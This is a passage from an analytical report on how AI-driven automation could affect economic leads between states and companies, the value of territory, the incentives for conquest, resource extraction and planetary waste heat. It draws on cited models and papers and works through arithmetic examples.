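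A company would find it easier to coordinate than a country would, and Davidson considers whether one could outgrow the rest of the world. In his scenario, the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before rivals match its AI, while the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in that time. If it doubled every year, it would reach only about $1.7 trillion. Davidson first thought monthly doubling unlikely, but later added a note calling it more plausible because the company's AI would by then have improved itself well beyond AGI. The company would still need a government willing to allow this growth.

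Secrecy might be easier than Davidson expects. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) considered a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much, because they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four years after the United States to build a bomb. If a thirty-year lead was enough for dominance in the industrial era, a lead of four months to three years might be enough in a world moving that fast.

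The argument is stronger if AIs do the research. Few people would know the important secrets, and a foreign government could not recruit the AIs as spies. Human engineers who took a year to work out how a new robot was made would be copying something obsolete. But a rival with nearly equal AI could copy faster, and it would have the finished product to start from. The strength of the argument therefore depends largely on how far behind the rival's AI is, and for how long.

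Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but failed because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo's explanation is that whole economies leak much more than AI projects do. That is probably right, but it would also make a state's industrial lead harder to protect, since robots, smelters and power stations are spread across a whole economy.

Kokotajlo later realised that his argument was wrong to treat a lead in ideas as a lead in time. If a project is 30 ideas ahead and its rival discovers 10 a year, the lead is three years. If the rival starts discovering 100 a year and the gap is still 30 ideas, the lead is less than four months. In the *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he imagines a leader that gets 90% of its new ideas from public sources, which its rival can also use. Its lead in time would shrink dramatically as progress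 sped up. He still thinks dominance is possible if a large part of the important research, perhaps 30%, happens inside one organisation.

### RAND's model of lasting leads

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the American research organisation RAND, models this dispute. Two blocs compete, and one starts ahead. The model tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, in how widely they use AI and in the hardware they have to run it. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour completely.

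The simplest version has plenty of hardware and investment that responds quickly. Once the head start is over, two equations describe what happens, with the gaps on a logarithmic scale:

- yearly change in the quality gap = a × quality gap + b × use gap
- yearly change in the use gap = c × quality gap + d × use gap

If a and d are negative, rivals tend to catch up. b measures how much a bloc learns from using its AI, and c measures how much better AI leads to wider use. The lead fades if a + d is below zero and a × d is greater than b × c. For example, if a and d are both −0.2, either gap would halve on its own in about three and a half years, and a × d is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.1, b × c is 0.01 and the lead fades. If they are both 0.9, b × c is 0.81 and the lead grows, even though rivals are good at copying.

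Scarce hardware at first limits how widely the leader can use its AI. But the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware, use more AI, learn more and earn more again. A shortage of chips or electricity can therefore end up protecting the richer bloc's lead.

Sytsma ran 4,000 twenty-year simulations, with head starts of 3 to 24 months and widely varying assumptions. Depending on the head start and how fast investment responded, the lead faded in 20 to 24% of runs, and the leader became at least a hundred times as rich as the follower in 39 to 62%. A longer head start hardly changed how often the lead faded, but it made these extreme gaps more common, raising their share from 46 to 62% of runs when investment responded quickly.

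These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The simulations drew values of *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of them assumed from the start that a lead in AI quality reinforces itself, and in this model such a lead never fades. The upper limit of 0.50 partly reflects the simplifying guesses that half of all progress in AI software matters for quality and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after rivals copy it.

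Of the 2,024 runs that ended with a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a self-feeding lead. The other 82 were among the roughly 1,500 runs in which rivals' technology tended to catch up, so about one in eighteen of those runs ended with a hundredfold gap. Where the lead grew without reaching a hundredfold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after twenty years. The model gives good reason to think a lead could last even when ideas spread, but extreme dominance comes almost entirely from the assumption that ideas spread too slowly for rivals to catch up.

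Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. Among runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap, strong restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure prevented it in 93% of those without a self-feeding lead, but in only 12% of those with one. The restrictions worked better when imposed earlier. Even so, a state with a fifth of the leader's income could hardly impose them unless it controlled something the leader couldn't replace.

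### What AI models and chips tell us so far

Researchers can already partly measure how fast rivals catch up, at least in AI itself. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while companies keep a closed model's files private. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how long open models took to match earlier scores of the best closed ones. On December 3, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

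Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets about 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in hacking skills at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions developers can see, but eight to ten months on private tests.

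Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* describes open models as consistently 6 to 18 months behind closed ones, even though their developers have far smaller budgets. This is good evidence that AI techniques spread within months. Whether a few months matter depends on how fast industry grows. If AI leads turned directly into industrial ones, a 93-day lead would make the leader's industry about 19% larger than its rival's if industry doubled every year, and eight times as large if it doubled every month.

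The open-weight gap could also widen, since its size depends partly on companies choosing to publish their models' weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning open weights and decided against it, while Leicht (2026), in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, sees Chinese companies moving away from open release. These comparisons also leave out models that companies keep for their own use. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects closed developers to gain an advantage by training directly on user feedback, which is the loop between use and quality in Sytsma's model.

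Export controls on chips try to hold rivals back by limiting their equipment rather than their access to ideas. A Chinese developer has still come within about three months of the best public models, though the gap might have been smaller without the controls. A developer can get a high benchmark score with just enough chips to train a model and run it on a test, but replacing millions of workers requires enough to run it millions of times over. Controls could therefore slow a rival's industry even if they did little to hold back its best model. Leicht argues that followers are already falling further behind in access to chips because they can't raise as much money.

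The gap between rivals' AI models may be a poor guide to the gap between their industries. A rival that obtains a model file can run it the same day, but one that obtains the plans for a robot factory still has to find a site, connect the power, order the tools and learn to run the line.

Past technologies also reached many countries long before those countries made full use of them. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença 2026), a technical note for Coefficient Giving, draws on a study by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri of 25 technologies in 139 countries. Over two centuries, technologies began to reach poorer countries sooner, but the gap between richer and poorer countries in how intensively they used them widened. Non-Western countries on average used a technology 47% as intensively as Western ones. A state could likewise have nearly the same AI as the leader but far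 fewer machines for it to run.

China leads in making robots, so a country that led in AI models might still trail in hardware and have to copy China's.

### States without frontier AI

Most countries will not build the most advanced AI, and a delay in getting its benefits could cost them a great deal, even if they eventually get them all. Latham-Proença models a strong AI boom, in which growth in the leading economies rises from 2% to 18% a year over fifteen years as machines take over all remaining tasks. Poorer countries get the same boost ten years later. To isolate the cost of the delay, Latham-Proença compares two versions of the same poorer country, one that adopts AI at once and one that adopts it ten years later.

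By year 25, the early adopter is 4.95 times as rich as the late adopter. This ratio is e^(0.16 × 10), since the extra growth is 16 percentage points and the delay is ten years. After that, both grow at the same rate, and nothing in the model closes the gap. As in Davidson's formula, the lead in time stays fixed while the lead in size widens, but here the widening stops when growth stops accelerating.

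The estimate of a ten-year delay has two sources, the spread of past technologies and the cost of automation. Personal computers, mobile phones and the internet reached slow adopters about six to eight years after fast ones, and Latham-Proença adds a few years because poorer countries then use technology less intensively. Cost also delays adoption, because firms automate a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker, which happens later where wages are low and machines are expensive to finance and run. If machines are ten times more expensive relative to workers in a poorer country, and machine costs halve every three years, automation becomes worthwhile there about ten years later.

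The growth figure is less certain. Latham-Proença takes the 18% from another model and says that nobody can estimate how many tasks machines will end up doing. If they took over three-quarters of the remaining tasks, growth would peak at about 12% and the final ratio would be about 2.7. If they took over half, the ratio would be about 1.8. If the leaders doubled their output every year, a ten-year delay would produce a ratio of more than 800. Such returns would probably make firms adopt the technology sooner, but would not by themselves provide a reliable power grid or foreign currency to pay for machines.

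The gap could close later if the boost to growth were temporary, because the followers would still be growing quickly after the leaders had slowed down. It could also close if followers grew faster than leaders, as Japan once did. Latham-Proença thinks that would require growth to come from ideas that anyone can copy, rather than from machines, whose owners expect to be paid.

The model leaves out politics, and governments may decide who gets AI. Leicht points out that Anthropic included no firms or governments outside the United States when it first released its Claude Mythos model to selected users in April 2026. A few American firms had a two-month head start. The later export controls on Claude Fable 5 cut off access worldwide. Leicht expects more such restrictions, because American companies and officials worry about copying, misuse and shortages of computing power.

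Countries without frontier AI could still become richer, but Leicht fears they would fall so far behind the leaders that they became irrelevant, with little that the leaders wanted to buy and too little industry to defend themselves. Leicht is especially worried about "middle powers", countries with advanced economies but no leading AI company, and thinks they would make things worse by trying to be self-sufficient. A government that shut out the best foreign AI would raise its own firms' costs, then have to protect those firms from imports, and then protect their customers. South Korea and Taiwan sheltered industries and later returned to world markets, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world at the time, whereas a country that sheltered itself from an industrial explosion would be growing more slowly.

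This is more pessimistic than Davidson's picture of German factories full of German-built robots. Both could be right at different times. Early on, a leader in AI would need existing factories, skilled workers and suppliers such as ASML, and the countries that had them could ask for a large share of the profits or guaranteed access to the best models. Their bargaining position would weaken as the leader's own machines became able to do the same work, so a German government that waited until American robots could build chipmaking equipment would have much less to offer.

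## What a large territory would be worth

Land has little to do with which countries are rich today. Qatar ranks last of 163 countries for the amount and quality of its land in an index by Chatham House, a London policy institute, yet its income per person is among the highest in the world. Japan pays for imported ore and fuel with what its factories earn. Singapore has about 8,000 people per square kilometre, compared with two or three in Canada and Australia, according to figures Shulman gave 80,000 Hours. It became wealthy through manufacturing and trade in services.

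Large powers tend to have plenty of land. All the G7 countries are among the top 17 in the index, but it covers good government as well as soil and forest, so rich countries score well partly because they are well run. Farmland made up most of Britain's wealth in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, before industry and overseas assets overtook it.

Japan and Singapore prosper because skilled people add most of the value to what they sell. If machines could do that work, any state could build more of them, but the supply of sunlight, land and ore would stay fixed. Shulman thinks existing capital goods might then lose value relative to natural resources and the legal right to use them.

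Suppose a hectare of solar panels produces 1,000 megawatt-hours a year, which sell for $30 each. If panels and upkeep cost $27,000 a year, the landowner can charge at most $3,000 in rent. If robots cut those costs to $5,000 and the price of electricity stayed the same, the rent could rise to $25,000. But land would become valuable only when good sites ran short. Until then, other producers would build on empty desert and charge less, so the price would fall. At $6 a megawatt-hour, the landowner could get no more than $1,000.

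### Solar power from a tenth of the land

How soon sites would run short depends partly on how much electricity a hectare can produce. Bolinger and Bolinger (2022), in *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*, used satellite images to measure 736 American solar farms, 92% of the large ones built from 2007 to 2019. The typical recent farm with fixed panels produced 1.10 gigawatt-hours per hectare a year, and the typical farm with panels that follow the sun produced 0.97.

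The average output of a solar panel differs by only about a factor of two between the best and worst countries, according to the World Bank (2020). The Star's *The top global solar power potential hotspots* (2023) ranks Namibia first, with 5.38 kilowatt-hours a day for each kilowatt of panels, compared with 3.88 in China. At China's output, a solar farm with the same spacing as American fixed-panel farms would produce about 1.2 gigawatt-hours per hectare a year.

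The table is a rough calculation made for this report from rounded national figures for land area and recent electricity use. It assumes that panels produce one gigawatt-hour per hectare in all six countries. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is 1,000 gigawatt-hours. The last column shows how many times electricity use could double before exceeding the panels' output.

| State | Land area, km² | Solar output from a tenth of it, TWh a year | Present electricity use, TWh a year | Output as a multiple of use | Doublings left |
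|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.1 million | 91,000 | 4,200 | 22 | 4.4 |
| China | 9.4 million | 94,000 | 10,400 | 9 | 3.2 |
| Russia | 16.4 million | 164,000 | 1,200 | 137 | 7.1 |
| Canada | 9.0 million | 90,000 | 600 | 150 | 7.2 |
| United Arab Emirates | 71,000 | 710 | 170 | 4 | 2.1 |
| Singapore | 740 | 7.4 | 57 | 0.13 | none |

Singapore already uses more electricity than solar panels on a tenth of its land could produce. Even covering the whole island, runways included, would produce only about 30% more than it uses now. If output doubled every year, China would fill a tenth of its land with panels in about three years and Canada in about seven. If output doubled every 20 months, as Binder estimates for an economy that reinvests half of what it produces, China would take a little over five years and Canada about twelve. Growth would be slower at first, since Binder expects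 the first doubling of energy output to take about four years.

Changing any of the assumptions by a factor of two changes the count by only one doubling. Solar farms in Russia and Canada might produce half as much as the table assumes, because sunlight is weaker there and fixed panels need wider spacing at high latitudes. They would also produce much less in winter. Electric vehicles, heating and steelmaking could double today's electricity use before the industrial explosion began. But panels are improving, and typical fixed-panel farms built in 2019 produced a third more per hectare than those built in 2011. A government that used a fifth of its land instead of a tenth would gain one doubling.

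A tenth of a country is a lot of land to cover with solar panels. Bolinger and Bolinger measured only the ground that panels and equipment occupied, which at one Nevada solar farm was 69% of the leased site. At that ratio, panels on a tenth of a country would need sites covering about a seventh of it. *Global Photovoltaic Power Potential by Country* (Suri, Betak and colleagues, 2020) excludes rugged, very remote and built-up land and dense forest from its main estimates, and a stricter version also excludes cropland and conservation areas. These exclusions reflect today's costs and laws. Robots could make remote sites cheaper to develop, and a government that feared its rivals might build on protected land.

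### A lead counts first and territory later

Differences in the cost of building solar farms have mattered more so far than differences in sunlight. A kilowatt of capacity at a large solar farm cost $879 in China in 2018, $2,302 in Russia and $2,427 in Canada, according to figures that Suri and colleagues reproduce. That gap is wider than the gap in sunlight between the sunniest and cloudiest countries. A panel in Namibia produces nearly 40% more electricity than one in China, but Namibia is not a major solar producer.

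Territory would begin to matter as the leading states filled theirs. Suppose China and Russia both start from their present electricity use and grow at the same pace. China fills a tenth of its land with solar farms after 3.2 doublings and stops. Russia needs 6.3 doublings to catch up, so if output doubles every year, it passes China about three years after China stops. But if Russian solar farms produce half as much as the table assumes, Russia's limit is 82,000 TWh and it never catches up, so a large area is a poor measure of a state's potential.

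A small country with a lead in technology would do well at first. For example, two countries might have equal industries that can both double their output every year. The small one has room to grow fourfold and the large one sixteenfold, but the small one starts two years earlier. By year two it has filled its land and produces four times as much as its rival. The large country catches up in year four, so the two-year head start keeps the small one ahead for four years. By year six the large country produces four times as much as the small one.

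The limit is much tighter for the United Arab Emirates. Panels on a tenth of its land would produce about a sixth of the electricity the United States already uses. Panels on all of it would produce 7,100 TWh, which US electricity use would exceed before it had doubled once. Small states that attract industry with permissive rules, as Shulman expects the Emirates might, would still need space for it.

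A reader commenting on Forethought's paper about outgrowing the world argues that even a small nation could do it if it led in AI by years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a severe trade embargo. Trade is crucial because a small country that had filled its own land could keep growing only with resources from outside.

Forethought considers a scenario in which the United States produces 90% of world output because it has better technology. Other countries would catch up once the United States could improve its technology no further, unless it had already made its lead permanent by claiming unowned resources, especially in space.

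A small early leader would therefore have to buy what its own land could not provide, lease land elsewhere, acquire more territory or accept that larger states would overtake it. Leasing could work very well, since a company from a small country might own robot factories and solar farms in another country's desert, much as firms own foreign mines today. Davidson asks in the same paper whether American companies could eventually buy up most of the world's physical capital. But a host government could tax foreign-owned factories, or seize them once it had learned to run them. It might also refuse the lease if it feared that a tenant with a much larger army would never leave.

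### Nuclear power, imports and the sea

Nuclear power would do the most to make energy supply less dependent on land. A one-gigawatt reactor running all year produces about 8.8 TWh, more than solar panels covering a tenth of Singapore would. Seven reactors would meet Singapore's current electricity demand, and a hundred would supply fifteen times that demand.

Heat would then become a local problem, even before the planet reached any limit on how much it can shed. Reactors turn only about a third of their heat into electricity, and machines turn nearly all of that electricity back into heat. A hundred reactors and the machines they powered would release about 400 watts per square metre of Singapore, roughly twice the average sunshine there. Seawater could carry much of this heat away. Nuclear power could give a small coastal state several more doublings, but the state would have to import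 reactor fuel and find sites that its citizens would accept.

Imports already make up for a shortage of land. Chatham House describes food and timber as "virtual land", because a country that buys wheat doesn't need the fields to grow it. Importing aluminium could save a country from building a solar farm, since smelting takes so much electricity. Ore would be a smaller problem than energy. Binder calculates that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so an automated economy could pay far more for minerals without slowing much. Oil is the exception, and he expects cheap reserves to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. The Gulf states would then have to rely on their deserts and their investments.

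A state that depends on imports needs willing sellers and something to sell them. Singapore now sells the work of skilled people and well-run companies, which would be worth much less if every country could copy it. A lead in AI could give it something else to sell for as long as the lead lasted. Chatham House warns that land-poor countries could lose out if competition for land pushed up their import bills or supplies ran short. It also sees a risk of a new scramble for resources in which powerful countries exploit other people's land.

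Building at sea would help some crowded countries far more than others. Under international law, coastal states have the right to produce energy up to 200 nautical miles from shore, unless a neighbour's waters are in the way. Japan's zone covers about 4.5 million square kilometres, about twelve times its land area. Solar panels on a tenth of it would produce about 45,000 TWh a year, half as much as panels on a tenth of the United States, if output per hectare were the same. Storms, salt and deep water would make panels at sea much more expensive than panels on land. Singapore would gain little, because Malaysian and Indonesian waters surround its own.

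### Whether conquest has paid

A state that could not buy or lease enough territory might try to seize it. Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, concluded that ruthless invaders could profit from industrial societies by crushing opposition and forcing people to collaborate. His evidence came from the German occupations of both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He was disputing the view of most scholars in the 1990s, who assumed that seizing an advanced country no longer paid because its people would strike, sabotage and resist until the occupation cost more than it earned.

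Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, points out that Liberman's question excluded the cost of the war and any response by other states. Liberman accepted that conquest usually loses money once these are included. Brooks also thinks the cases over-represent easy targets. France fell quickly in 1940 and was then easy to occupy, but Britain, which fought off the German attack, might have been much harder to hold.

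The Soviet empire is the only case from after 1945, and it supports Liberman's argument the least. Brooks cites a RAND estimate that the empire's costs reached 3% of Soviet output in 1980 and that nearly two-thirds of the money went to Eastern Europe. In 1988 a report shocked the Soviet premier by putting subsidies to the East European allies at $17 billion a year.

Brooks accepts that repression can work, but argues it yields less in an economy built on knowledge. Skilled people can flee, and machines are worth less without the workers who know how to run them. Investors stop financing risky ideas because an occupier can't convince them it won't confiscate the profits. The occupier also has to watch its workers, which is harder with engineers than with miners, and close supervision tends to reduce innovation.

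Brooks adds that an invader might capture only part of a supply chain. For example, a conquered country might make a car's transmission while other countries make the engine and body. Foreign firms would look for new suppliers, and the captured factory would soon be out of date. Money is even easier to move. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, its troops searched bank computers and found that the cash had already been transferred abroad electronically.

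These arguments are good reasons to doubt that invading Japan or Germany would be profitable today. But they are mostly deductions about how investors and workers would behave, and there are few recent conquests to test them against. Brooks himself says no single one is decisive.

### Conquest when machines do the work

Automation would weaken most of these protections, because they depend on the invader's need for the people it conquers. If the engineers fled, the mines would remain, and an invader with its own AI would not need the former staff to run captured machines or invent better ones. It could supervise its own robots without guessing what they were thinking. It could also finance new factories from its own output, so it would matter less if local investors were afraid to invest.

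Land could then be worth more to an invader than the work of the people living on it. At $30 a megawatt-hour, the electricity from solar panels on a tenth of Canada's land would sell for $2.7 trillion a year, somewhat more than Canada's present output. An invader would have to pay for the panels, and so much extra supply would probably lower the price. But the income would come from land and machines, so the invader could collect it without Canadians' cooperation.

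Automation could also make conquest much worse for the conquered population. The occupiers Liberman studied had to keep people alive and working to profit from them. An occupier with automated labor might see the inhabitants mainly as a source of resistance, and could expel them without losing any production it cared about.

The argument is stronger for land than for supply chains. A captured robot factory that needed foreign chips would still be hard to run, like Brooks's transmission factory. Companies could also wipe their AI models before an invader reached the data centre. Scattered production would offer protection until the invader could make everything itself, and states would probably reach that point well after automating most ordinary work.

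Growing at home would also be a better investment than war at first. Capturing an undamaged economy as large as its own would double a state's output. If output doubles every year, the state could get the same gain from a year of peaceful investment. A war that delayed growth by more than a year would therefore leave the state worse off than if it had stayed at peace, even if it won. The temptation to seize land would grow once the state had filled its own territory and could no longer double its output there.

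### What could still deter an invader

Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to expect that the largest territories would remain safe from invasion. The United States, Russia and China could each destroy an invader's cities, and land for solar farms would not be worth that loss. Canada and Australia have no nuclear weapons and rely on an ally's willingness to fight for them. Deterrence would fail against a state whose decisive strategic advantage let it disable its rivals' nuclear forces. A state that wanted to use its industrial lead to take land would therefore have reason to work on missile defences and ways to find submarines.

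Conventional defence might also become easier. Brooks notes that scholars of war already thought better reconnaissance favoured the defender, and automation would let a thinly populated country build drones without needing soldiers to operate them. Suppose a defender needs one weapon for every three an attacker has. It could hold out against a rival that produced twice as much, but not against one that produced eight times as much, which is the gap a three-year lead creates if production doubles every year. Easier defence would therefore protect countries that automated at about the same time as their neighbours far better than those that automated late.

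Defenders could also blow up their own power stations and robot factories so that an invader would gain little from the war. This threat should discourage attacks aimed at industry, but it would do less to protect a desert or an ore deposit, because an invader that could double its output in a year or two could replace the lost machinery. Radioactive contamination would do more lasting damage to the land, but few governments would want to threaten to contaminate their own territory.

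States that annex territory also face political penalties, because annexation violates an international norm. Brooks found that most conquests in the second half of the twentieth century led to substantial economic sanctions. Chatham House says the war in Ukraine has severely damaged Russia's international standing and its opportunities to trade, though Russia is still a "land superpower" that typically supplies about a fifth of the world's wheat exports. Sanctions do the most harm when an invader depends on foreign suppliers and customers. They would do much less harm to an automated economy that could make its own chips and supply its factories from its own mines.

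Governments can also get resources abroad without fighting. Brooks argues that the growing ease of foreign investment makes states less willing to conquer. A government that can lease a desert for fifty years at a reasonable rent has little reason to invade it. States that refused all foreign industry on their land, or kept changing the terms, would weaken this protection against invasion, especially if their neighbours had run out of room.

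## How far resources on Earth could be exploited

A state with plenty of land, owned or leased, would still have to decide how intensively to use it. It could start by building more mines and power stations like those industrial countries already have. After a few doublings of output it might cover deserts with solar panels, and after a few more it might build on the sea. Eventually the planet would have trouble shedding the heat from all the machines. Foreigners would suffer more of the damage as the scale grew, because mine waste mostly harms people nearby, while warm air crosses borders.

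### More mines and poorer ore

Miners take the best ore first. Binder assumes that halving the metal content of ore doubles the rock that miners must process, and with it the equipment they need. Typical copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now. People have mined around 800 million tonnes of copper and still use nearly all of it, so an economy with twice as many buildings and machines would need about 800 million more. Binder's estimates for larger economies are:

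| Size of economy | Copper in the poorest ore that miners would need | Mining equipment per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 1 |
| Twice as large | 0.37% | about 1.4 times as much |
| Five times as large | 0.25% | 2 times as much |
| Ten times as large | 0.15% | 3.3 times as much |

Iron matters much more to a growing economy, and it is so plentiful that extracting ten times as much would raise equipment needs by at most 40%. Binder's figures imply that poorer ore would lengthen a doubling time of ten and a half months by only about a week, because mining is a small part of the economy.

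The estimates are less reliable beyond tenfold growth. In rock that contains less than about 0.1% copper, the copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium, which makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, could replace copper in most wiring. An aluminium cable is thicker than a copper cable that carries the same current, but weighs half as much.

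Some rarer elements are harder to replace. Magnets for motors that run hot contain dysprosium, which occurs mixed with other rare earths. Binder estimates that a large expansion could require processing 50 to 100 tonnes of material for each tonne of dysprosium that manufacturers wanted. A reader of his series argued that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. This is plausible for gold, because common rock contains only a few parts per billion, and a year's supply would require processing hundreds of billions of tonnes of rock.

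Binder's metal-by-metal estimates have a real gap because they omit gold and silver, but a shortage of either probably wouldn't stop growth. Electronics needs only about 300 tonnes of gold a year, and people already own over 200,000 tonnes, mostly as jewellery and bars. Silver is a greater worry, since solar panels and electronics use much of each year's supply, though copper can replace some of the silver.

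Mining waste may do more harm than the shortage. At the ore grades in the table, producing another 800 million tonnes of copper would require crushing about 200 billion tonnes of ore, over forty times what copper mines now process in a year. Mines store the residue behind dams, and villages downstream bear most of the risk. Rivers can also carry the damage abroad, as in 2000, when a dam burst at a gold-processing plant in Baia Mare, Romania, and the cyanide it released killed fish in Hungary and Serbia.

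### Oil, coal and the cost of going electric

Oil would run short much sooner than metals. Producers could still recover about 1,500 billion barrels, roughly as much as they have extracted so far. Binder estimates that a third of past extraction, about 500 billion barrels, went into building the structures and machines that exist today. Expanding that stock to four times its size would take another 1,500 billion barrels, or all the remaining recoverable oil.

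Even that is optimistic, because it leaves out fuel for transport and heating during construction. With those included, a single doubling would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil, leaving too little for a second. A commenter pointed out that companies already make oil from gas and coal, but they would have to do so on a vastly larger scale.

Gas could support an economy eight to ten times today's size before reserves became a serious constraint, and coal could support an even larger one. Binder therefore expects the climate to limit the use of both before supply does. His figures imply that building an economy ten times today's size in the way today's was built would take roughly 1,200 billion tonnes of coal. Burning it would release about 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, nearly as much as humanity has emitted since 1850. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC),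 the United Nations body that assesses climate science, estimates that each 1,000 billion tonnes causes 0.45°C of warming, so the coal would add nearly another degree, possibly within a decade or two. The worst effects would fall on people in hot and low-lying countries, many of which would have had no part in the industrial expansion.

A state could avoid this by running its industry on electricity from solar panels and reactors, but its economy would grow more slowly. Binder estimates that, at today's production costs, an electrified economy would take closer to two years than one to double. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* compares economies that have dropped everything only human workers need and run their plants as hard as they could in a national emergency. With today's mix of fuels, output could double in about 7 months. With solar power, it would take about 17 months, because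 solar farms need so much equipment that they take 1.6 years to produce enough to replace themselves.

The gap may be wider in practice. Binder assumed four hours of battery storage in one calculation, but another commenter objected that this is not nearly enough to make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed. Cheaper panels and batteries would narrow the gap.

At those rates, if two states began with equal economies and only one burned fossil fuels, its economy would be nearly four times as large as the other's after two years. That state would keep all of the extra output but suffer only part of the warming. Coal is a worse problem than it appears from the depletion figures because the temptation to burn it is greatest early in the race, when a few months of growth could decide who leads.

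### Deserts under solar panels

Deserts offer strong sunlight and cheap land. Covering a fifth of the Sahara with solar farms like today's would produce about six times the electricity the world now uses. People also live in deserts, including herders who move their animals between wells, and fenced solar farms would block their routes. Governments of desert countries might earn enormous rents while the herders received little.

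A faster build-up could use Binder's plastic-film panels, which would last only one year. To supply 100 terawatts, about five times the power that humanity gets from all sources today, they would have to cover around 2.5 million square kilometres. They would need more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain, though producers could get iodine from seawater and Binder thinks a design without caesium should be possible. At 1,000 terawatts, the panels and their batteries and cables would also need more tin and nickel than today's reserves hold. Reserves include only what miners can extract profitably now, so higher prices would enlarge them.

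Disposal would be harder than supply. The film weighs about 100 grams per square metre, so at 100 terawatts crews would have to collect at least 250 million tonnes of it every year, containing about 6 million tonnes of lead. That is more than half the weight of the plastic the world now produces each year. Torn film could release lead into the soil and eventually into groundwater, and some aquifers lie under several countries, such as the one beneath Egypt, Libya, Sudan and Chad. Film that lasts a year suits an economy trying to grow quickly, but a government that wanted to protect its deserts would probably accept slower growth and build panels that last for decades.

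Large solar farms could also change the weather elsewhere. Panels are darker than sand, so they absorb more sunlight and warm the air. In climate simulations, covering a fifth or more of the Sahara with panels increases rainfall in the desert and reduces it in parts of the Amazon. The models simplify both the panels and the clouds, so their prediction that rainfall would shift is more reliable than their predictions of where.

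### Building on the sea

Factories and floating solar farms would probably begin in sheltered coastal water, which is calmer and closer to ports. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that most of the open ocean is effectively a desert, because nutrients sink out of reach of the sunlight, while life flourishes near coasts and where currents bring the nutrients back up. Builders would therefore tend to start where there is a lot of marine life, though covering the emptiest waters would do less harm.

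Solar panels floating at sea would shade the plankton that fish depend on, and power stations would discharge warm water. Fishing communities would be harmed first, including foreign ones, since many fish spawn in one country's waters and grow up in another's. Storms would scatter broken panels along other countries' beaches.

Fewer people would be around to object in more remote areas. Shulman noted that states have claimed only a minority of the Earth's surface and that most sunlight falls on the oceans and Antarctica. A state that had filled its own territory could keep expanding on the high seas if other states let it. Liners and fishing fleets could sail around a few thousand square kilometres of solar panels but would struggle to avoid a few million.

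### Why the planet would heat up

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A computer chip heats up as it calculates, and a lorry's motion becomes heat in its brakes, its tyres and the air. The planet can lose this waste heat only by radiating it into space.

According to Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*, humanity uses about 20 TW, or 2 × 10^13 watts. The Earth's surface is 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, so the average is:

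2 × 10^13 ÷ 5.1 × 10^14 ≈ 0.04 watts per square metre

This is tiny compared with the roughly 240 watts per square metre of sunlight the Earth absorbs. It is also small compared with the effect of greenhouse gases and other human influences on the climate, which the IPCC put at 2.7 watts per square metre in 2019.

If energy use rose a hundredfold and all of the increase came from fuels or reactors, waste heat would reach about 4 watts per square metre. That is close to the IPCC's figure of 3.9 for the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The planet would warm until it radiated that much more heat to space. One degree would be enough if nothing else changed, but warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. The IPCC therefore expects about 3°C of eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide,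 and a similar amount of waste heat should have a broadly similar effect.

A hundredfold rise in energy use takes fewer than seven doublings, so an economy that doubled its use every year would reach it in under seven years, and one that doubled every 26 months would take about fourteen. Energy Central extrapolates the historical growth rate, at which the same rise would take two centuries. After four centuries at that rate, energy use would exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth, and the surface would be about as hot as boiling water. A simple radiation calculation gives roughly the same temperature. The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show whether people would let the growth continue.

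The heat would first do damage near the machines. If a country the size of the United States released all the heat in the hundredfold case, it would add about 220 watts per square metre across that country, roughly as much as sunshine does. Wind and seawater would carry much of the heat to other countries. Unlike carbon dioxide, which stays in the air for centuries, waste heat stops when the machines stop, although the oceans would take much longer to cool.

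### Why solar panels add less heat

A typical nuclear plant turns only a third of its heat into electricity. For each unit of electricity, it releases two units of heat into the air or water, and the electricity becomes a third unit of heat wherever someone uses it. The planet's surface would not otherwise have received any of this heat. Fusion plants would have the same problem if they used steam turbines.

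A solar panel uses energy that was already arriving. Most of that sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, so the only new heat comes from light that the ground would have reflected. Suppose a panel reflects 10% of the sunlight and turns 20% into electricity. Bright sand reflects about 35%, so the panel adds heat equal to 25% of the sunlight, or 1.25 times the electricity it produces. The same method gives:

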